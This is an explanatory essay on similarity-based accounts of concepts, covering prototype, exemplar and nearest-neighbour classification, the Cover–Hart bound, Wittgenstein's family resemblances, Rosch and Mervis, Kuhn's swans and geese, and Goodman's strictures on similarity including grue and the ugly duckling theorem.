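# Similarity to Paradigm Cases and the Relativity of Similarity

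## Extending a concept by resemblance to known cases

According to similarity-based accounts, a concept applies to whatever sufficiently resembles the cases from which someone learned it. Philosophers and psychologists developed these accounts largely in reaction to an older view that a concept is a definition. The stock example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Concepts* (2005) is "bachelor", which applies to a thing if and only if it is an unmarried man. Such a definition settles every new case in advance. But for most everyday words ("chair", "dog", "game"), nobody has produced a definition that survives counterexamples, and people still apply these words to new things.

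People learn a concept from a finite set of cases and then have to decide whether it applies to new things. The cases that they learned from and that count as clear members are the concept's *paradigm cases*. The concept's *extension* is the set of things to which it applies, and to extend a concept is to apply it to a new thing. For a machine-learning system that sorts inputs into categories, the paradigm cases are its labelled training examples, which are inputs paired with the answers the system should give.

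### Three rules and one map

In *Bridging the Gap between Similarity and Causality*, the philosopher Bloch-Mullins (2018) uses a cat called Sylvester to explain two of the things that resemblance to known cases can mean. On the *prototype account*, a person's concept of a cat is a statistical summary of what cats are like (they have fur, they purr), and the person compares Sylvester with that summary. On the *exemplar account*, the person has no summary and compares Sylvester with remembered cats, such as their own and the neighbours'. A prototype classifier assigns a new item to the category whose average or central member it most resembles, while an exemplar classifier sums the item's similarities to all the remembered members of each category and picks the category with the largest total.

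Statisticians have a simpler procedure, the *nearest-neighbour rule*, which gives a new item the label of the closest known case. A widely used variant gives it the most common label among the *k* closest cases, where *k* is a small number such as 3 or 5.

An invented example shows how far the three can diverge. A collector has sorted twelve shells into kinds A, B and C, four of each, and recorded each shell's length and weight. A thirteenth shell, marked "?", is 5 cm long and weighs 5 g.

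```
weight (g)
 9 |  .  .  .  .  A  .  .  .  .
 8 |  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
 7 |  .  .  .  .  .  B  .  .  .
 6 |  .  .  .  .  .  .  B  .  .
 5 |  A  .  .  C  ?  .  B  .  A
 4 |  .  .  .  .  .  .  B  .  .
 3 |  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
 2 |  C  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
 1 |  C  C  .  .  A  .  .  .  .
   +---------------------------
      1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9   length (cm)
```

To apply the rules, the collector needs a measure of distance. The obvious one is the straight-line distance on the map, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in length and weight. Similarity is then a quantity that falls as distance grows, commonly e^(−d), where d is the distance. It equals 1 for two shells at the same spot, about 0.37 at distance 1, and nearly 0 by distance 6.

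| Rule | What it calculates | A | B | C | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | distance to the average of the category | 0 | 1.8 | 4.1 | A |
| Exemplar | summed similarity to the members | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.38 | B |
| Nearest neighbour | distance to the closest member | 4 | 2 | 1 | C |

The four A shells are each 4 units from the new shell, but their average position coincides with it, so comparing the new shell with each group's average gives A. The closest of the twelve shells is a stray C, so the nearest neighbour gives C. One B shell is exactly 2 units away and the other three are slightly further, but together they outweigh the stray, so adding up the similarities gives B. A vote among the three nearest neighbours also gives B.

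Even the result of the exemplar rule depends on how steeply similarity falls with distance. If the collector uses e^(−2d) instead, which gives distant cases less weight, the stray C shell scores 0.14 and all the B shells together score 0.05, so the result changes to C.

### Distance presupposes dimensions and units

A more serious weakness than the choice among rules is that distances on the map depend on the units of measurement. Suppose the collector measures length in millimetres instead of centimetres and leaves the weights in grams. The stray C shell, which was 1 unit from the new shell, is now 10 units away. The two A shells that are also 5 cm long are still 4 units away, because they differ from the new shell only in weight. The nearest neighbour is now an A. The exemplar totals also favour A, and the prototype of A still coincides with the new shell, so all three rules now agree,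 although only the unit of length has changed.

The textbook chapter *Nonparametric techniques* illustrates the same effect with a map on which shrinking one axis to a third of its length gives the test point a different nearest neighbour, with a different label. The common remedy is to rescale the data so that every dimension has the same range. The classification then no longer depends on the choice of units, but it does depend on which cases are in the collection, since one exceptionally long shell would compress the differences in length among all the others.

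Two differences can also be combined by "city-block" distance, which adds them, as if one had to walk along streets instead of in a straight line. On the original map, in centimetres, this pushes the B shells further away than the stray C shell and changes the exemplar classification from B to C (0.28 against 0.37). According to *Nonparametric techniques*, the choice among such measures generally depends on convenience of computation, and prior knowledge about the data seldom offers much guidance.

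A *respect* is a feature or dimension on which someone compares two things, and a *feature weight* is how much a difference in that respect counts towards overall dissimilarity. Going from centimetres to millimetres multiplied the differences in length by ten, and leaving colour off the map gave colour a weight of zero. So the collector had fixed the respects and their weights before any rule could be applied. This is the arithmetical version of Nelson Goodman's objection that things are similar only in some respect or other.

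Recording everything about a case does not solve this problem. *Nonparametric techniques* treats a grey ten-by-ten-pixel image of a handwritten 5 as a point in a hundred-dimensional space, with one dimension for the brightness of each pixel, so nothing in the image is left out. Shifting the 5 three pixels sideways, however, puts it much farther from the original than an unshifted 8 is. A nearest-neighbour rule working on raw pixels would then classify the shifted 5 as an 8. The chapter's solution, tangent distance, in effect allows each stored digit to be shifted, rotated or thinned slightly before its distance from the new image is measured. This works very well provided the designer already knows which changes leave a digit the same digit, and that knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the pixel distances.

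### Dimensions that a network learns

In machine learning, a program can also find the dimensions itself. A *neural network* is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its first layer takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightnesses of pixels, computes weighted sums of them, and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. The next layer does the same with the results, and so on until the last layer produces a score for each possible label. The image classifiers in *Levels of Representation in a Deep Learning Model of Categorization* (2019) are neural networks trained on photographs with labels such as "crow", "sunset" and "car".

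Training starts from more or less arbitrary parameters. A program runs labelled examples through the network and calculates a single number, the loss, which is large when the scores favour the wrong labels. It then works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would lower the loss, and adjusts all the parameters slightly in those directions. This procedure is called *gradient descent*, and training repeats the step a very large number of times.

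An input's *representation* at a layer is the list of numbers the layer produces for it. One can measure distances between representations, just as between shells on the map, and two photographs of crows with hardly a pixel in common may be close together. The dimensions depend on the training examples, the labels, the network's architecture and the details of training, and no designer chose them one by one. A different set of labels could therefore have produced a different map.

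### The bound of Cover and Hart

Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, proved a general result about the nearest-neighbour rule, a crude procedure that copies the label of the closest case. They compared the rule's error rate with the *Bayes error*, the lowest rate that any rule could reach even with full knowledge of how often each label occurs for each set of measurements. The Bayes error is usually above zero because items with the same measurements can belong to different categories.

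Suppose that at one spot on a map with two categories, nine shells in ten are B and one in ten is A. The best policy there is to answer B every time, which fails 10% of the time. As the number of known cases grows without limit, the closest known case lies practically on the same spot, so its label also has a 90% chance of being B and a 10% chance of being A. The nearest-neighbour rule gives the new shell that label, so it fails whenever the two shells' labels differ, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%.

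In general, if p is the smallest error that any rule could achieve at a spot, the nearest-neighbour rule has an error there of 2p(1 − p). The lecture notes *Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* then average this over the whole map. Writing R* for the Bayes error and R for the limiting error of the nearest-neighbour rule, they get

R* ≤ R ≤ 2R*(1 − R*).

So the error is at most twice the lowest possible error, R*. With c categories, the upper limit becomes R*(2 − cR*/(c − 1)), which is also never more than 2R*. Commenting on the result in *This Week's Citation Classic*, Cover (1982) wrote that the nearest neighbour contains half the classification information in an infinite sample. Using more neighbours brings the limiting error closer to R*.

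Cover and Hart proved their inequality by assuming that the probabilities vary smoothly across the map, apart from exceptions too rare to affect the average. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, showed that the two-category inequality holds without this assumption, for every distribution of numerical measurements and labels. He gave two short proofs, one of them due essentially to the statistician Charles Stone. Devroye still assumed that the old cases and the new item are drawn independently from the same source.

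The bound also applies only in the limit, as the number of cases goes to infinity. According to *Nonparametric techniques*, the only general results for finite collections are negative. The error can approach its limit arbitrarily slowly, and adding cases can even increase it for a while. This is why the theorem is compatible with the trouble over millimetres. Rescaling an axis doesn't change the Bayes error, and with unlimited cases the closest one converges on the new item whatever the units, so the bound holds in both centimetres and millimetres. With twelve shells, the answer depends on the units, and the theorem doesn't help in choosing them. It doesn't help in choosing the dimensions either, because R* is only the lowest error attainable from the recorded features.

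The theorem offers no assurance about things unlike any known case, and its proof shows why. If P is the probability that a case from the source falls inside a small circle around the new item, the probability that all n known cases miss the circle is (1 − P)ⁿ. When P is above zero, this shrinks towards zero as n grows, so a close neighbour eventually turns up, though it may take many cases. With P at one in a thousand, a collection of a thousand cases still has a 37% chance of containing none inside the circle. But if the source never produces anything near the new item, P is zero and the chance of a miss stays at 100% however many cases are collected.

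Suppose the twelve shells all came from one beach, and the thirteenth is a 30 cm shell from another ocean. The rule still gives it the label of the closest shell in the collection, however different the two are. The rule can also mislabel a shell from another beach whose measurements are close to those of many shells in the collection, if shells of that length and weight are one kind on the first beach and another kind on the second. So "the same source" has to cover the labels as well as the measurements.

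### Three questions about an extension

Claims about resemblance get muddled easily, because there are three different things one might want to know.

How people or trained models extend a concept is an empirical question. For people, there is evidence for both prototypes and exemplars, some of which Bloch-Mullins reviews. People classify typical members of a category faster than atypical ones, as one would expect if they compared items with a prototype that summarizes the category. But a summary alone would not predict that people also classify items they have met before more easily than equally typical new ones, or that they classify new items faster when those items resemble a familiar member, even when those items are further from the prototype.

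To measure how well a rule predicts labels, one holds back some labelled cases, applies the rule to them and counts the mistakes. Cover and Hart's theorem is about this kind of accuracy, and it would be true even if no one had ever classified anything by its nearest neighbour. A rule that closely mimics human judgment may still predict some set of labels badly.

The labels used to judge whether a concept has been extended correctly may themselves be wrong. If everyone who supplied labels had classed whales as fish, a rule that did the same with each new whale would have a low measured error rate despite misclassifying whales. On the definitional view, correctness hardly needed separating from psychology, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the same definition both guided a person's sorting and determined what the concept applied to. Similarity accounts have no such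 definition to fill both roles. Rey (1998), in *Concepts*, describes "two-factor" theories, in which an internal component of a concept helps to explain what people think and do, and an external component determines what in the world the concept applies to. His example is water. Arguably people have that concept because they have dealings with H₂O and defer to experts about what it is. If so, a different chemical that matched water in every respect anyone had thought to compare would be classed as water by resemblance but would not be water. Counting errors would not expose the mistake as long as the people supplying the labels relied on the same respects.

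## Games and the categories whose members share no single feature

The definitional view could easily explain how people extend the word "game" if all games, and nothing else, shared some feature. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein (1953) argued that they share no such feature. In section 65, an imaginary objector complains that Wittgenstein has discussed "language-games" (activities in which people use words) at length without saying what makes them all language. Wittgenstein admits this and replies that no single thing does. He then uses ordinary games to show how one word can cover many activities that have no single feature in common.

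### Wittgenstein's survey of games

Wittgenstein warns the reader not to assume that games must have something in common because they share a name, but to look at them and see. Many games involve competition between players, but patience, a card game for one, does not. A player can still win or lose at patience, whereas a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it does neither. Chess and tennis both take skill, though of very different kinds, and ring-a-ring-a-roses takes hardly any. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is still amusing, but a serious game of chess may not be.

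Comparing games, Wittgenstein finds "a complicated network of similarities overlapping and criss-crossing". He calls these similarities *family resemblances* because build, eye colour and gait recur among relatives in the same way. Shawver, in *Aphorism 65-69 from Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*, illustrates this with four faces. Al and Jack have the same eyebrows, Al and Bob have the same smile, and Bob and Elmer have the same ears. Jack and Elmer share none of these features and are connected only through Al and Bob.

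Wittgenstein also compares a concept to a thread, which gets its strength from the overlap of many fibres, none of which has to run the whole length. Similarly, he suggests, people call a new kind of thing a number because it is directly related to several things they already call numbers. Someone might object that all the members do share a property, that of having feature A or feature B or feature C, and so on. Wittgenstein rightly dismisses this as playing with words, since any collection shares a property of this kind, just as a teaspoon and the Danube share the property of being either a teaspoon or the Danube.

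He also says that nobody has drawn a boundary around "game", so people aren't failing to put into words a boundary they already know. Someone can draw one for a special purpose, just as someone can define a pace as 75 cm, but people could measure in paces before that. To explain what a game is, one describes some games and says that these "and similar things" are games. In section 71 he insists that giving examples is not a second-best substitute for a missing definition. The teacher gives examples and intends the learner to take them in a particular way.

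Much depends on taking examples of games in the right way. In one of Wittgenstein's examples, someone asks him to show the children a game, he teaches them to gamble with dice, and the other person protests that he didn't mean that sort of game. Dice games resemble other games in many ways, but this one was taught to children. The person need not have had dice in mind when making the request, and no list of resemblances among games would have shown that the request excluded gambling.

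### Counting shared features

Wittgenstein's only data were what his readers could recall about games. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, looked for the same pattern in six everyday categories: furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. They chose 20 items from each, ranging from very typical to marginal (for furniture, from chair to telephone). They gave 400 psychology students six items each and a minute and a half per item to list its features, so that 20 students described every item. Two judges then removed features that were plainly false and added features that plainly applied to an item but that nobody had listed for it.

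Each feature gets a weight from 1 to 20, equal to the number of the category's 20 items that have it. An item's family-resemblance score is the sum of the weights of its features. If ten items have legs, having legs adds 10 to each of their scores, while a feature that only chairs have adds 1 to the score of a chair.

Rosch and Mervis also built artificial categories out of letters, which are small enough to score by hand. One of them has six members, and the letters play the part of features:

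| Member | Number of members containing each letter | Score |
|---|---|---|
| JXPHM | 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 | 15 |
| XPHMQ | 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 5 | 19 |
| PHMQB | 3 + 4 + 5 + 5 + 4 | 21 |
| HMQBL | 4 + 5 + 5 + 4 + 3 | 21 |
| MQBLF | 5 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 | 19 |
| QBLFS | 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 | 15 |

Students learned categories of six letter strings in which no letter occurred in all six, and the first and last strings had no letter in common. The experimenters had scrambled the letters in the strings. The students made about half as many errors on the two middle strings as on the two outer ones (2.8 against 5.5 on average). They also classified the middle strings faster after practice and ranked them as more typical.

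For the real categories, the researchers compared the scores with other people's ratings of how well each item fitted their idea of the category. The rank correlations ran from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons, where 1 means identical orderings. Using the logarithms of the counts, to give very common features less weight, hardly changed the result. Four of the six categories had exactly one feature that applied to all 20 items, and the other two had none. Most of these shared features, such as "you eat it" for fruit, were no use as definitions.

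The study also suggests why people feel so sure that a common feature must exist. The five most typical vehicles had 36 features in common, and the five least typical had 2. For clothing, the numbers were 21 and 0. Someone who hears "vehicle" and thinks of cars, trucks and buses will find many shared features, and may not think of skates and elevators, which were also on the list.

These correlations are strong, but they concern how typical a member is, not whether something is a member. One can't calculate a score without already knowing the members, because each feature's weight is the number of members that have it. The score also has no cut-off for membership. If someone proposed HMQBZ as a seventh member of the letter category, it would score 4 + 5 + 5 + 4 + 0 = 18 on the existing counts. That is higher than two of the actual members, but the method doesn't determine whether HMQBZ belongs.

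### Typical odd numbers

People judge some members of a category to be better examples than others even when the category seems to have an exact definition, so graded typicality does not by itself show that a category has no definition. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, repeated earlier experiments of Rosch's with two sorts of category. Psychologists had already studied categories like sport, vehicle, fruit and vegetable. The other categories, odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure, seem to have exact definitions. People graded the members of all of them. They rated some odd numbers as better examples than others, and they confirmed more quickly that the better examples belonged to the category. In a third experiment, the researchers first asked new participants whether membership in each category was a matter of degree. The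 participants judged that "odd number" was well defined, but they still graded the odd numbers.

An odd number is a whole number that 2 does not divide evenly, and no odd number is odder than another. People still give graded ratings for odd numbers, as they do for fruit, so graded ratings can't show that fruit lacks a definition. Armstrong and colleagues outline a dual theory, on which people have a concept and a separate procedure for identifying its members. Typicality could then belong to the identification procedure and vary by degrees, while membership stayed all-or-nothing.

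This is largely consistent with Rosch and Mervis, who had already written that they expected family resemblance to apply to categories with formal criteria as well as to those without. But their correlations can't support the inference from graded typicality to graded membership. The evidence that furniture has no defining feature has to come from the lists of what students thought of in ninety seconds, and these would omit a defining feature that nobody thought to mention.

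McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, tested whether category membership itself is unclear. They asked 30 students to decide, for 540 pairs such as "apple, fruit", whether the first thing belonged to the second category, then repeated the task in another session. The students agreed with one another about typical members and unrelated things. On intermediate items, such as bookends as furniture, they disagreed with one another and often with their own earlier answers. According to a summary quoted in *Concepts Don't Work That Way*, students changed 22% of their answers on intermediate items and under 3% on clear ones.

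Some of that wavering may come from ignorance. A student who hesitates over whether an olive is a fruit could ask a botanist. But no discovery about bookends would settle whether they are furniture, so such cases are better evidence for Wittgenstein's claim that nobody has drawn the boundary.

### Why a walk is not a game

A family-resemblance account has trouble excluding things that clearly fall outside a concept, though it can allow for unclear cases at the edge. Bernd Prien (2004), in a philosophy paper also titled *Family Resemblances*, gives the example of going for a walk. A walk exercises the body, people take one for recreation, and it isn't useful for anything. Football, tennis and ring-a-ring-a-roses share several of these features, but a walk is not a game. If resembling games were enough to make something a game, walks would be games, and so would everything else, since any two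 things are alike in some respect (Goodman gives a general argument for this).

Requiring more shared features doesn't obviously help separate games from other activities. A long walk with friends, which isn't a game, arguably has more in common with a round of golf than poker does.

One reply is that only some similarities count, but this requires saying which ones. Prien prefers to treat resemblance as necessary but not sufficient for membership. He reads section 67 as a claim about how concepts grow over time, with resemblance determining only which existing concept people extend when something new fits none of them. Another reply appeals to neighbouring concepts, so that a thing falls outside one category partly because it fits another. Wittgenstein comes close to this in section 75, where explaining what a game is includes mentioning things one would scarcely count as games. The philosopher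 and historian of science Thomas Kuhn developed the idea much further.

### Ducks, geese and swans

Kuhn, in *Second Thoughts on Paradigms*, wanted to explain how physics students learn to see a new problem as like one they have already solved. He grants that when people talk of similarity, it is natural to ask "similar with respect to what?" But if teachers could answer that in full, they could state the answer as a rule, and students would work through examples only to practice applying it. Kuhn thinks people can learn to see similarities without first having the answer.

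His illustration is a small boy, Johnny, at the zoo with his father. Johnny already knows what birds are. His father points out a swan. Johnny points to another bird and calls it a swan too, and his father tells him it's a goose. He gets the next swan right, then calls a duck a goose, and his father corrects him again. After a few more rounds Johnny can tell swans, geese and ducks apart as well as his father can, though he may be unable to say what a swan is.

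On Kuhn's account, the afternoon changed how Johnny sees the birds. At first, the differences among swans stood out to him as much as those between swans and geese. By the end, he noticed the length and curve of the neck more and other differences less, so the birds fell into three clusters with empty space between them.

The corrections answer the objection about permissiveness. A goose resembles a swan in dozens of ways, and a child who had seen only swans would have no reason not to call it a swan. When the father refuses to call a goose a "swan", he shows Johnny where the word stops applying and gives him evidence about which differences matter. Similarly, a walk would not count as a "game" because it is more like other walks than like games.

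Labels can't impose just any pattern of similarity, however. Kuhn describes a computer version in which each input is a string of digits. The machine applies a separate function to the digit at each position and treats the results as the coordinates of a point in space, where distance measures dissimilarity. If a teacher specifies which inputs belong together and which apart, the machine can look for functions that produce clusters, but Kuhn notes that for some inputs there are none. For example, suppose the inputs are pairs of binary digits, and the teacher groups 00 with 11 and 01 with 10. Whatever the functions are, the four inputs form the corners of a rectangle, with the members of each group diagonally opposite each other. Each input is then at least as close to both members of the other group as it is to its own partner. So Johnny's new sense of similarity depends both on his father's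 corrections and on how the birds vary.

Rosch and Mervis have experimental evidence that an item's typicality also depends on how much it overlaps with neighbouring categories. They made a category of letter strings that all had the same family-resemblance score, and students found the strings about equally typical. Other students learned it alongside a rival category that used some of the same letters. They made an average of 7.1 errors on the strings that shared the fewest letters with the rival and 12.6 on those that shared the most, and they ranked the strings with the least overlap as the most typical.

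### A bird in the gap

Johnny can learn from the contrast with geese that a goose is not a swan, but the contrast helps him much less with a bird halfway between the two. Suppose, with invented figures, that geese have necks of about 30 cm and swans of about 60 cm, and that Johnny meets a bird with a neck of 45 cm. The contrast counts equally against "swan" and "goose". A nearest-neighbour rule would still classify the bird, but the result would depend on whether Johnny had happened to meet an unusually long-necked goose or short-necked swan.

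Kuhn accepts that a bird midway between clusters has no name. He thinks this does no harm because such a bird is unlikely to turn up. Part of what Johnny learned from his father is that there are no swan-geese, though Kuhn allows that a visit to Australia might change that expectation. If Johnny met a series of birds intermediate between swans and geese, he would have to divide them by definition.

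Drawing the lines in advance would not have solved Johnny's problem. If he draws them tightly around the birds he has seen, the next slightly unusual swan falls outside. If he draws them so widely that the categories meet, a bird halfway between them has a name, but he loses the information that no such birds exist.

Comparing the birds in another respect would break the tie, but the afternoon at the zoo doesn't determine which respect to use. If the halfway bird weighs as much as a goose but calls like a swan, its classification depends on whether the boy goes by weight or call. If neck, weight and call had always gone together at the zoo, the father's corrections would have been consistent with the boy relying on any of the three.

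Contrast also can't limit a category in a direction where it has no neighbouring category. Ducks and geese limit "swan" only in the direction of shorter necks. An ostrich has a longer neck than any swan, so a child who had to choose among the three words by neck length would call it a swan, much as the nearest-neighbour rule labels the shell from another ocean. Johnny can decline to choose only if he has some idea of how similar a bird must be to known examples for a word to apply, and he can't get that from being told that geese aren't swans.

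Kuhn's answer needs agreed neighbours and empty space between them, and games probably have less of both than waterfowl do. When Rosch and Mervis asked students what a thing might be if it was not furniture, or not a vehicle, they got no consistent answers for any of their six broad categories. For chairs and cars, the students readily named neighbours such as stools and trucks. "Game" seems closer to a broad category like "furniture" than to a narrow one like "chair". People can also fill the space around games whenever they like by inventing new activities. Suppose two friends on a walk start pointing out herons, then keep count, then agree that whoever spots fewer buys lunch. By the end they are playing a game, but they can't tell when it became one by comparing their outing with chess, tennis and other people's walks.

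## Goodman's airport luggage and the relativity of similarity

Johnny's halfway bird resembles a goose in weight and a swan in call, so he can't name it until he decides which likeness matters. In "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1970), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman (1906–1998) argued that every judgment of similarity depends on such a decision, though people usually make it without noticing.

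### Four bags at the check-in desk

Goodman's best-known example is the luggage at an airport check-in desk. A spectator may notice the shape, size, colour, material or make of the bags. The pilot cares mostly about weight, and the passengers care about where each bag is going and who owns it. So which bags are most alike depends on who compares them and when, as well as on the bags themselves.

Goodman doesn't describe any particular bags, but it is easy to invent four on which the three people disagree completely.

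| Bag | Colour | Weight | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | 8 kg | Lisbon |
| 2 | red | 23 kg | Oslo |
| 3 | black | 8 kg | Oslo |
| 4 | black | 23 kg | Lisbon |

A spectator who sorts by colour groups bag 1 with bag 2. The pilot groups bag 1 with bag 3, and a passenger flying to Lisbon groups it with bag 4.

Suppose bag 1 is the paradigm case of some new word, and a learner has to find another thing the word applies to. Counting shared features doesn't help, because bag 1 shares exactly one of the three features with each of the other bags. The learner gets an answer only by giving one feature more weight than the rest.

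Those weights can change quickly. Goodman imagines three glasses, two filled with a colourless liquid and one with a bright red liquid. He might well say that the two colourless ones are the most alike. But one of these contains water and the other hydrochloric acid, while the red liquid is water with vegetable dye in it. If he is thirsty, whether he can drink the liquid matters more than its colour, and the two glasses of water become the most alike.

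### The seven strictures

The luggage and the glasses come near the end of the essay, after seven claims about what similarity can't do:

1. Similarity does not make one thing a picture of another (a dime is not a picture of another dime), and it is no fixed measure of how realistic a picture is.
2. It does not determine which marks on paper are instances of the same letter or word.
3. It does not determine when two events are performances of the same work, or repetitions of the same action or experiment.
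4. It does not explain metaphors, such as calling a sound soft.
5. It does not justify predictions.
6. Similarity between pairs of things is not enough to define the qualities they have in common.
7. Similarity is not the possession of common characteristics, and nobody can measure it by counting them.

The second stricture bears directly on concepts, since a letter of the alphabet is a category that children learn from examples. Goodman prints a lower-case "a", a "d" and a capital "A" in a row. The "a" looks more like the "d" than the "A", so overall resemblance would sort the marks wrongly. Requiring instances of a letter to be alike only in the right respect leaves the problem of specifying that respect. Some people had proposed topology (roughly, that one can stretch any "a" into any other without cutting or joining lines), but Goodman draws counterexamples. The best he can offer is that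 all instances of "a" are alike in being instances of "a", which is true but says no more than that all a's are a's.

Discussing metaphor, Goodman suggests that having the same word apply to them may itself be one way things are similar, whereas people usually assume that the word applies because the things are similar. He thinks the same may hold for literal words. If it does, games resemble one another partly in that people call them games. That could well be true of established games, but it doesn't help the two friends counting herons decide whether to call their outing a game.

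### Why every pair shares the same number of properties

Goodman's seventh stricture is the most general. If sharing at least one property makes two things similar, then everything is similar to everything else. Plato has Protagoras make this observation, in a passage that the blog post *Similarity* (2010) sets beside Goodman's essay, and Protagoras adds that it isn't fair to call things alike because of one small point of likeness. If similar things must instead share all their properties, then nothing is similar to anything else. The obvious compromise is to count shared properties, so that two things are more similar the more properties they share.

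Goodman answers that every pair shares the same number of properties. He treats membership in each class of objects as a property. Each of the four bags can be either in or out of a class, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 classes. The table sorts them by whether they include bags 1 and 2.

| | Bag 2 in | Bag 2 out |
|---|---|---|
| Bag 1 in | {1,2}, {1,2,3}, {1,2,4}, {1,2,3,4} | {1}, {1,3}, {1,4}, {1,3,4} |
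| Bag 1 out | {2}, {2,3}, {2,4}, {2,3,4} | { }, {3}, {4}, {3,4} |

Bags 1 and 2 share four classes, because once both are in, there are two choices for bag 3 and two for bag 4. The same reasoning applies to any other pair. With n objects, n − 2 of them remain after one has fixed the pair, and each of these can be in or out, so any two objects share 2^(n−2) classes. Each of the two also belongs to 2^(n−2) classes that exclude the other. (Goodman leaves out the empty class, so his total is 2^n − 1.)

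In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, the philosopher Ben Blumson turns this into a degree of resemblance by dividing the number of properties two things share by the number that at least one of them has. Bags 1 and 2 share 4 properties, and each has 4 that the other lacks, so their degree of resemblance is 4/(4 + 4 + 4), or 1/3. These three counts are equal for any pair in any finite collection, so the result is always 1/3.

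"Red or going to Lisbon" is true of exactly the three bags in the class {1,2,4}, though the class may look more like an arbitrary list than a property. Satosi Watanabe, a physicist who worked on pattern recognition, proved a version of the result for predicates (expressions such as "is red") instead of classes. He named it the theorem of the ugly duckling, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because it would make an ugly duckling and a swan just as similar to each other as two swans are.

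Blumson's reconstruction of the proof allows new predicates to be built with "and", "or" and "not", and counts predicates as the same if they necessarily apply to the same things. Two colours, two weights and two destinations give eight complete descriptions, such as "red, 8 kg and going to Lisbon". Every predicate is equivalent to a list of complete descriptions joined by "or". Each description can be on or off the list, so there are 2^8 = 256 predicates. A bag satisfies a predicate if its description is on the list, so two bags with different descriptions share the predicates that list both. The other six descriptions can each be on or off the list, so any two such bags share exactly 2^6 = 64 predicates.

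Nobody believes that all pairs are equally alike, so some part of the argument must be rejected. Blumson rightly points out that the result already holds for small finite collections, so infinity is not the cause. Goodman's remark that all the numbers become infinite, and therefore equal, when the universe is infinite might suggest otherwise. The remaining assumptions to question are that every predicate corresponds to a property and that all properties count equally.

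### Three discs and no common colour

The sixth stricture is about philosophers who hoped to define qualities in terms of similarity. They would start with a relation that holds between two things whenever the two share some quality. A quality such as redness would then be a class of things that all stand in this relation to one another, and to which nothing else could be added without breaking that condition.

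Goodman's counterexample has three discs. One is half red and half blue, one is half blue and half yellow, and one is half yellow and half red. Any two of them share a colour, so the definition groups all three as having a single quality, even though no colour is on all three.

A second set of three discs could have one that is red and blue, one red and yellow, and one red and green. Any two of these discs also share a colour, but here all three share red. Someone who knew only which pairs were similar couldn't tell the two sets apart. They would also need to know in what way each pair is similar.

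This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to build qualities out of resemblance alone. Wittgenstein avoids it because he never claimed that the overlapping likenesses among games add up to one quality, and his account makes games rather like the first set of discs. But he still faces the difficulty about the fourth disc. A green and yellow disc shares yellow with two of the original three, and whether that is enough to include it depends on what the group was for.

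### Grue emeralds

Goodman argues in his fifth stricture that the future will be like the past in some way whatever happens, so knowing that it will be like the past doesn't help us predict anything.

He illustrates this with a graph on which the measurements so far lie on a straight line. Suppose they are 1, 2 and 3 at positions 1, 2 and 3. The line y = x passes through all of them and predicts 4 at position 4. But the curve y = x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) also passes through all of them, whatever c is, and predicts 4 + 6c. So whatever the next measurement is, some choice of c puts it on the same curve as the earlier ones, and in that respect it is "like" them.

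Goodman's famous example of the same difficulty is the invented word "grue". Given a future date, say the start of 2050, a thing is grue if someone examines it before then and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. As Burke puts it, a thousand emeralds examined before the date would confirm that emeralds are grue as much as that they are green. Yet the first generalization implies that emeralds first examined from 2050 on will be blue, and the second that they will be green.

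Grue is closely connected to the ugly duckling. Suppose a vocabulary distinguishes only green from blue and "examined before 2050" from "not examined before 2050". It has four complete descriptions and therefore 16 predicates. A green emerald examined before 2050 shares four of these, including "green", with a green emerald not examined before then, and four, including "grue", with a blue one not examined before then. The abstract of Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, presents grue and the ugly duckling as examples of a single phenomenon covered by one general theorem.

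The date in the definition of "grue" doesn't show that "grue" is an odder word than "green", because which word needs a date depends on which words a speaker starts with. Suppose some people grew up with "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" applies to things that are blue if someone examines them before 2050 and green otherwise. They would need a date to define "green", which would mean "grue if someone examines it before 2050, and bleen otherwise".

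According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, the example shows that learning by induction requires a distinction between projectible predicates and others. A predicate is *projectible* if past cases of it support expectations about new ones. Goodman's test in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* was entrenchment, or how much people have used a predicate in past predictions. They have used "green" a great deal and "grue" almost never. Goodman thought that such inductive practice might set the standards of similarity rather than be guided by similarity. Entrenchment explains fairly well why people with a common history expect the same thing. It gives much less reason to think they are right, since a community that had long used "grue" would have been equally successful so far. Observing emeralds will eventually settle which prediction was correct, but no similar observation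 will settle whether counting herons was a game.

### Empty or idle

Anyone who explains concepts by resemblance therefore faces a dilemma. If they don't say in what respect things are alike, the explanation is empty, because everything resembles everything else in some respect. If they do say, resemblance seems to add nothing, since "These two bags are similar in being red" means only that both bags are red.

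Goodman compares similarity to motion. It makes no sense to ask whether something is moving without specifying a frame of reference, such as the ground or the train. Specifying the frame completes the statement that it is moving. Specifying the respect in which two things are similar also removes an ambiguity, but Goodman says it makes the statement that they are similar superfluous.

Calling the word "similar" idle is fair for "similar in being red" but less fair for "similar in weight". Suppose a baggage handler has learned "light" from 8 kg bags and "heavy" from 23 kg bags, and now lifts an 11 kg bag. It doesn't weigh the same as any of the others, but it is closer in weight to the light ones. The handler had to compare the differences in weight to find that out, even though the respect had already been named.

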